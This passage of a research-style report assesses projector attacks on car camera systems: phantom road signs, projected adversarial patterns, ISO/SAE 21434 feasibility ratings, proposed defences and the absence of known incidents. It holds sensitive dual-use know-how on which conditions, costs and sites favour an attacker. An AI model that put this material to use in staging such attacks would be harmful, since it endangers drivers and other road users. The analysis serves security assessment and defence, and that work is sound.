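These calculations treat 2% as the rate per sign, but the group tested individual images. A car's camera normally captures several images of a sign, so the rate per sign depends on how the software combines them. The table uses the early version's figures, with 2.4% of phantoms accepted and 2% of real signs rejected per image.

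| Rule | Phantoms accepted | Real signs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One look, or ten looks that always agree | 2.4% | 2% |
| Ten independent looks, accept the sign if any look passes | 22% | Almost none |
| Ten independent looks, reject the sign if any look fails | Almost none | 18% |

The middle row applies to a car that stores a sign as soon as one look passes. Even with the later version's 99.4% detection rate, about 6% of phantoms would then get through in ten independent looks. Requiring most looks to agree would reduce both kinds of error, but only if the errors vary from frame to frame. A real sign with an odd background, for example, may seem suspicious throughout the approach.

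### One lens or two

Biton and colleagues attacked objects in the laboratory and compared detection with one lens of a two-lens camera and with both. In the two-lens test, they ran the detector on each view and kept the higher confidence score. This gives the detector another chance to recognise the object from a slightly different position, but it doesn't measure depth.

| Object, attacked detector | Score with one lens | Score with two lenses |
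|---|---|---|
| Model car, YOLOv3 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| Stop sign, YOLOv3 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Potted plant, YOLOv3 | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| Cup, YOLOv3 | 0.15 | 0.53 |
| Model car, Faster R-CNN | 0 | 0 |
| Cup, Faster R-CNN | 0 | 0.64 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the second lens would let YOLOv3 detect the model car despite the attack, but at 0.6 the detector would still miss it. The stop sign stayed hidden at both thresholds, and the second lens made no difference when the attack on the car targeted Faster R-CNN.

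Taking the higher of two scores would make two lenses look somewhat better through random variation alone. The figures also come from the early version of the paper, whose one-lens scores differ from the published ones, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

Biton and colleagues used the comparison to measure how robust their attack was and didn't develop the second lens into a defence. An attacker who prepared for both views could probably do better, since *VIPA* found that patterns computed from several views worked from more positions. Keeping the higher of the two lenses' scores would also make appearing attacks easier, because a phantom would need to fool the detector through only one lens.

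### Signed signs and shared maps

In *MobilBye*, Nassi and colleagues propose that each road sign carry a QR code containing the sign's type, its coordinates and a digital signature. A car would check the signature to confirm that the road authority had issued the code, then compare the coordinates with its own position. An attacker couldn't forge a valid code, and one copied from another sign would give the wrong location.

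The researchers call this the most effective countermeasure but report no tests of it. They acknowledge that false satellite-navigation signals could make a copied code appear to be in the right place.

Introducing the codes would also be difficult. As long as some genuine signs lack them, a car must either accept signs without codes, including phantoms, or ignore some real signs. The camera also has to read the code from far enough away. In the training pictures that Lovisotto and colleagues used, a stop sign was at most 90 pixels wide, so a code one-third as wide as the sign would be at most 30 pixels across. Even the simplest standard QR code is 21 squares across, and a signature would need a larger one. The car would need a much sharper picture or have to wait until it was closer to the sign to read the code.

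*MobilBye* also suggests three-dimensional signs, which a depth sensor could distinguish from flat projections. These would stop projector attacks, but not an attacker who put up a solid fake sign.

Its third proposal is a shared map built from drivers' reports, similar to the navigation service Waze. Cars would check the signs they detect against this map. Nassi and colleagues list internet access, hacking and false location signals as weaknesses. If cars added signs to the map automatically, a phantom that fooled several of them could enter the map and mislead later traffic. The paper reports no measured success rate or road trial for this proposal.

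Radio messages from other vehicles or from the signs themselves could provide another check on what the camera detects. Nassi and colleagues expect such systems to reduce the opportunities for phantom attacks but not eliminate them.

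## Risk assessments and the record of incidents

The likelihood of a projector attack on a public road depends partly on things that experiments don't measure, such as how hard the attack is to prepare and whether anyone tries it. Car-security engineers have a standard way to rate that difficulty, and a 2024 review applied it to projectors.

### How the car-security standard rates an attack

ISO/SAE 21434 is an international standard for cybersecurity in road vehicles. Engineers who follow it list the ways someone could attack a vehicle, rate the harm and the feasibility of each attack, and combine the two ratings into a risk value from 1 to 5. UN Regulation No. 155 requires a risk assessment of the whole vehicle for type approval.

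The standard doesn't prescribe a method for rating feasibility, but it gives three examples. The most detailed one adds up points for five factors, with more points for a harder attack. Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, list its example values:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time to find the weakness and develop the attack | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
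| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity, meaning the attacker's access to the target | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, custom-made 7, several custom-made items 9 |

A total of 0 to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low.

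A "high" rating means that the attack demands little of the attacker, and a total of 10 can't be converted into a probability. The list has no factor for ambient light or for the surface that a projection needs. An analyst could count the need for darkness under "window of opportunity", but the scale doesn't require it.

The standard's two other methods suit projector attacks even less. One rates attacks only by the attacker's route to the target, with network attacks rated high, adjacent-network attacks medium, local attacks low and physical attacks very low. A projector attacker has to be near the road but never touches the car, so an analyst could reasonably choose "adjacent" or "physical". The other method uses CVSS, a scoring system for software vulnerabilities. Breier and Hou calculate that an attack classed as physical can score at most 0.91 for ease of exploitation, and the standard's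 example scale rates anything up to 1.05 as very low.

### The highest risk rating for two projector attacks

Kühr, Hamad and colleagues used the points method in their 2024 review of camera attacks. Only four of the 38 attacks in their risk table received the highest risk value of 5, and all four use light. Two are projector attacks: Nassi and colleagues' phantoms, and Gnanasambandam and colleagues' projected pattern, OPAD. The other two are a laser attack on traffic lights and an attack that uses infrared light. The lens-ghost attack by Man and colleagues received a 3, partly because it requires some knowledge of the system.

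The reviewers' categories give these totals for the two projector attacks:

| Factor | Phantoms | OPAD |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Left out | Left out |
| Expertise | Expert, 6 | Expert, 6 |
| Knowledge | Black-box, 0 | Black-box, 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Tested at up to 100 metres, 0 | Tested at up to 10 metres, 1 |
| Equipment | Specialised, 4 | Specialised, 4 |
| Total | 10 | 11 |

Both totals correspond to high feasibility. The reviewers also rated the impact of both attacks as severe, a category for fatal injuries or the loss of a core vehicle function. Together, these ratings give a risk of 5.

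This result depends on how Kühr, Hamad and colleagues applied the standard's method. They left out elapsed time because they thought it would distort the ratings of attacks that exploit hardware, but they kept the original bands, which are meant for the sum of five factors. Dropping a factor can only lower an attack's total, so some attacks look more feasible than they would under the full method.

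They also replaced the window of opportunity with the distance at which the original researchers had tested the attack. Distance is relevant because an attacker who can stand further away has more places to set up, but it doesn't measure how often a suitable moment occurs. A projection that works from 50 metres away but only in the dark receives 0 points, the same as an attack that works at any hour.

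The next table shows how the phantom rating would change under other assumptions, using the reviewers' own bands and risk matrix.

| Assumption | Total | Feasibility | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the review | 10 | High | 5 |
| Up to a month of preparation | 14 | Medium | 4 |
| Moderate window of opportunity | 14 | Medium | 4 |
| Difficult window of opportunity | 20 | Low | 3 |
| Difficult window, but no expertise needed | 14 | Medium | 4 |

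The last row matters because the researchers who developed the phantom attack say it needs no special expertise. They are probably right if the attack projects a picture of a stop sign. They also told Threatpost that a drone and a portable projector cost only a few hundred dollars.

An attacker who uses an adversarial pattern also has to compute it. If OPAD took between one and six months to develop, its point total would rise from 11 to 28 and its feasibility would fall from high to very low. The review adds 11 points for white-box access, which alone would raise OPAD's total to 22, giving it low feasibility and a risk of 3. The review omits the most thoroughly measured projector attack, the projected stop-sign pattern of Lovisotto and colleagues. Its best results were against networks whose internals the researchers knew, so a rating based on those results would include the 11 points.

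The two top ratings are therefore good evidence that projector attacks deserve manufacturers' attention, because both attacks could have serious outcomes and don't require much of the attacker. But the reviewers didn't measure how often either attack would succeed on a road.

### Disagreement over the window of opportunity

Analysts who keep the window of opportunity in its original form disagree about what it means. Breier and Hou cite a 2022 paper by Greiner and colleagues, written from a car supplier's perspective, which reports that the points method gives inconsistent results that often don't reflect reality. They single out the window of opportunity as a factor that analysts understand very differently. Breier and Hou also cite Kamtam and colleagues, who found in 2025 that the factor doesn't distinguish remote attacks from physical ones and proposed estimating it by simulation.

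Breier and Hou show how much this can matter, using examples of attacks on a car's electronic components. One attack disturbs a chip with an electromagnetic pulse to get past a security check. It can receive any of the four feasibility ratings, depending on who attacks and how much other people have already published. If the impact is major, its risk value ranges from 1 to 4. The window of opportunity alone adds anywhere from 0 points to the total, for the car's owner, to 10, for a stranger who must remove and replace a part unnoticed. The medium band is six points wide, so this one judgement can move an attack from high to low feasibility.

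The same problem would arise with a projector. One analyst could rate the window of opportunity as unlimited because a stop sign stands beside a public road day and night. Another could rate it as difficult because the attacker needs darkness, a clear view and the right car, which may be in range for only a few seconds. Both ratings are defensible, but the first gives a phantom a risk value of 5 and the second gives it a 3.

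Elapsed time is also ambiguous. The first team to develop an attack may need months, but later attackers can use the published method. The difference could be large for a computed projection. Breier and Hou note that smart-card evaluators rate the effort of developing an attack separately from the effort of repeating it, but ISO/SAE 21434 does not.

Breier and Hou chose the point values themselves and haven't measured how much independent analysts disagree. They also say that attacks on sensors need a separate interpretation of feasibility, so their figures show a weakness in the scale but don't provide a corrected rating for projector attacks.

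### An attempt to reproduce a printed attack

In *Exploring the Feasibility of Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2023), Hamon and Junklewitz of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tried to judge feasibility by carrying out a published attack. They didn't use the ISO/SAE 21434 points or test a projector, but their study is the nearest case because the attack relies on a computed pattern on a traffic sign.

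The GRAPHITE attack produces a printed patch that makes a sign classifier give a wrong label chosen by the attacker. Hamon and Junklewitz examined whether a security analyst could reproduce the published results and whether the attack would work under realistic conditions.

Reproducing the results took considerable work because the paper left out some settings and the published code had faults that the researchers had to fix. Their version achieved an average success rate of 75.4% over simulated changes in the sign's appearance, close to the original program's 77.5%. When they used a different set of simulated changes, the rate fell to 55.0%. The pattern was apparently fitted to the particular changes its designers had chosen.

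They then altered the images more strongly. Success fell from a baseline of 70% to 35% when they brightened the picture and to 23% when they changed the perspective. It fell to 7% when they combined a brighter, more saturated picture and a changed perspective with small errors in the patch's colour and rotation. These were large, simulated changes, so the 7% is not an estimate for a real street, but it does show how quickly several moderate obstacles can reduce success when combined.

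In a laboratory, the researchers stuck printed patches on a real stop sign. Changing the lighting made little difference, but a small adjustment of the camera could determine whether the attack worked. Even with expertise in both AI and cybersecurity, they failed to find a reliable way to make effective patches. They concluded that such an attack on a real road would take significant resources and knowledge.

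This result is direct evidence about elapsed time, the factor that the 2024 review left out, but it covers only one attack by one team with limited time. Some of the difficulty came from printing and placing the patch, which a projector avoids. The result also provides little evidence about phantoms, which need no computed pattern.

Hamon and Junklewitz say the likelihood of such an attack is hard to estimate. Researchers have no solid data on why anyone would attempt one, and an attacker might achieve the same effect by defacing the sign. They add that their assessment would change if a single attack could reach a whole fleet. A roadside projector, however, affects only the cars that pass it.

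### Constraints outside the five factors

An attacker who knows a car well may still not know what it is detecting at a given moment. In their review of sensor attacks, Zhang and colleagues note that attackers rarely know a vehicle's exact sensors, software or current state. They criticise an attack that adjusts false satellite-navigation signals using the victim's own lidar image, which an outsider is unlikely to have.

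The same objection applies to a roadside projector. The attacker can see the lit sign but not the car's camera image or the detector's confidence score, so they can't tell whether the pattern is working and can't correct it in time. In the experiments by Biton and colleagues, by contrast, the program received a confidence score after every change to the pattern.

Zhang and colleagues diagram each attack as a series of steps from the sensor to the car's movement and list the conditions for each step. For phantoms, they assume that the system relies on the camera alone. For attacks on sign recognition, including projected patterns, they assume that the car has no map data to contradict the camera and that the traffic situation makes the error dangerous. For an attack that slows down the detector, they specify that a projector needs dark surroundings.

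In the risk assessments, an attack must also work in at least 90% of frames to count as reliably continuous, although tracking software can sometimes carry an error through the frames where the attack fails.

These conditions describe an attacker's problem better than the five factors do, but Zhang and colleagues deliberately kept their method qualitative and give no probabilities for the conditions. In a survey, 15 specialists each assessed one of the diagrams. More than 90% approved of how the method represents assumptions and constraints, but only 53% were satisfied with how it treats uncertainty.

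### The record of incidents

In early 2020, the researchers studying phantom attacks said that nobody had yet encountered one in the wild, according to Threatpost. The article doesn't mention a systematic search for incidents.

It is unclear whether this still holds in late 2026. The later reviews of camera and sensor attacks describe no malicious projection against a vehicle on a public road. But they covered research papers, not police files, regulators' crash reports, manufacturers' records or local news, so they could easily have missed an incident.

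Even if a careful search found no attacks, that would be weak evidence that none had occurred. Once the projector is off, the sign looks normal again. A driver whose car brakes without a visible cause would probably blame the car, and a driver whose car misses a speed limit may not notice. Failed attempts would be even less likely to appear in incident records.

A hypothetical calculation shows how much depends on detection. If people recognise and report each attack with probability *q*, independently of the others, the chance of having no reports after *n* attacks is

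(1 − *q*)ⁿ.

If 20 attacks have taken place and people had a 1% chance of recognising each one, the chance of no reports is 0.99²⁰, or 82%. If they had a 50% chance of recognising each one, the chance of no reports falls to about one in a million. With a 1% chance of recognition, there would still be a 5% chance of no reports after 300 attacks.

The true recognition rate is unknown, and it probably depends on how serious the outcome is. If a car only slowed slightly, there would be little reason to investigate. After a fatal crash, investigators may examine video and vehicle data, and witnesses may remember a bright picture on the road. The lack of known cases is therefore better evidence against frequent attacks with serious consequences than against occasional ones with minor effects.

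### Misreadings without an attacker

Driver-assistance systems sometimes make the same kind of error when nobody is trying to fool them. *bAdvertisement* describes the Tesla that stopped for a Burger King sign and another that mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light and tried to slow down. It also shows object detectors identifying people in bus and billboard advertisements as pedestrians.

The paper's test with a printed advertisement comes close to an accidental case. The researchers chose a lottery advertisement because its winning numbers resembled speed-limit signs, changed the number 35 on it to 30, and placed it in the camera's view. The Mobileye device read the 30 as a speed limit, and it did the same with a 50 that the researchers hadn't altered.

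These cases show that a harmless picture or light can cause the error that a phantom exploits, and that a car may act on that error. They aren't evidence of attacks, and they don't give an error rate, because nobody counted how many restaurant signs and moonlit nights the systems handled correctly. People are also more likely to share a video of a strange mistake than one of an ordinary drive.

Accidental errors also make deliberate attacks harder to recognise, because a manufacturer that receives a report of unexplained braking has many innocent explanations to consider before a projector attack.

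### Success as a chain of probabilities

An attack succeeds only if several things go right for the attacker. The probability that one attempt succeeds is

P(suitable light) × P(clear view and usable surface) × P(alignment) × P(wrong frames) × P(wrong manoeuvre) × P(no correction by the driver).

Each factor after the first is a conditional probability that assumes all the earlier steps have succeeded. For example, "wrong frames" is the chance of getting enough wrong frames, given suitable light, a usable surface and a correctly aimed projector. "Wrong manoeuvre" then covers tracking, stored signs, other sensors and the need to hide a sign each time the system checks for it.

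| Factor | Has anyone measured it? | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable light | Partly: the effect of light, but not how often suitable light occurs at real targets | Stop-sign tests at 120–600 lux indoors; Mobileye drives at different hours without lux readings |
| Clear view and usable surface | No rate for real roads | Researchers chose the signs, screens and other surfaces |
| Alignment | No separate rate | Fixed projectors, often 2 to 2.5 metres from the target |
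| Wrong frames | Yes | Mostly known networks in dim light; one outdoor study with a slow car |
| Wrong manoeuvre | No reliable rate for projections | Individual Tesla demonstrations; simulated drives with printed patterns |
| No correction by the driver | No | Test drivers knew about the experiment |

The surface may be less of an obstacle for phantoms than for computed patterns. In *bAdvertisement*, researchers projected speed-limit signs onto the leaves of a tree and drove towards it at about 25 km/h. The Mobileye device accepted the signs, although leaves are neither flat nor white. The test suggests that a flat, white surface isn't always necessary, but it doesn't establish a success rate, because the projector stood only 2.5 metres away and the paper doesn't give the light level or the number of drives.

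Multiplying the published rates would give a meaningless answer, because different teams measured them on different targets and in different light, and some of the factors depend on one another. For example, a phantom bright enough to fool the camera may also be easier for the driver to recognise as a projection.

All the figures in the next table are invented. The table compares an attempt at a dark site that the attacker has chosen and prepared with an attempt at a random place and time.

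| Factor | Chosen dark site | Random place and time |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable light | 95% | 20% |
| Clear view and usable surface | 90% | 10% |
| Alignment | 80% | 50% |
| Wrong frames | 90% | 90% |
| Wrong manoeuvre | 50% | 50% |
| No correction by the driver | 50% | 50% |
| **Overall** | **15%** | **0.2%** |

The attack is about 68 times as likely to succeed at the chosen site, even though the chance of producing enough wrong frames is 90% in both columns. An accurate laboratory measurement of that 90% would therefore not show the difference between the sites.

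An attacker would prefer the dark site, so the right-hand column doesn't show how likely a determined attacker is to succeed. Neither column measures the risk to an ordinary driver on a given trip, which also depends on how often people attempt attacks.

Even at the chosen site, the result depends heavily on the last two factors. If each could be anywhere from 10% to 90%, the overall probability would range from 0.6% to 50%. More precise measurements of wrong frames would barely narrow that range.

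None of the projector studies measured the overall probability that an attack would succeed on public roads. Nassi and colleagues came closest to measuring several factors together by repeating their Mobileye drives at different hours of the day and counting what the finished product displayed. But those drives used a white screen and a device that can't steer or brake.
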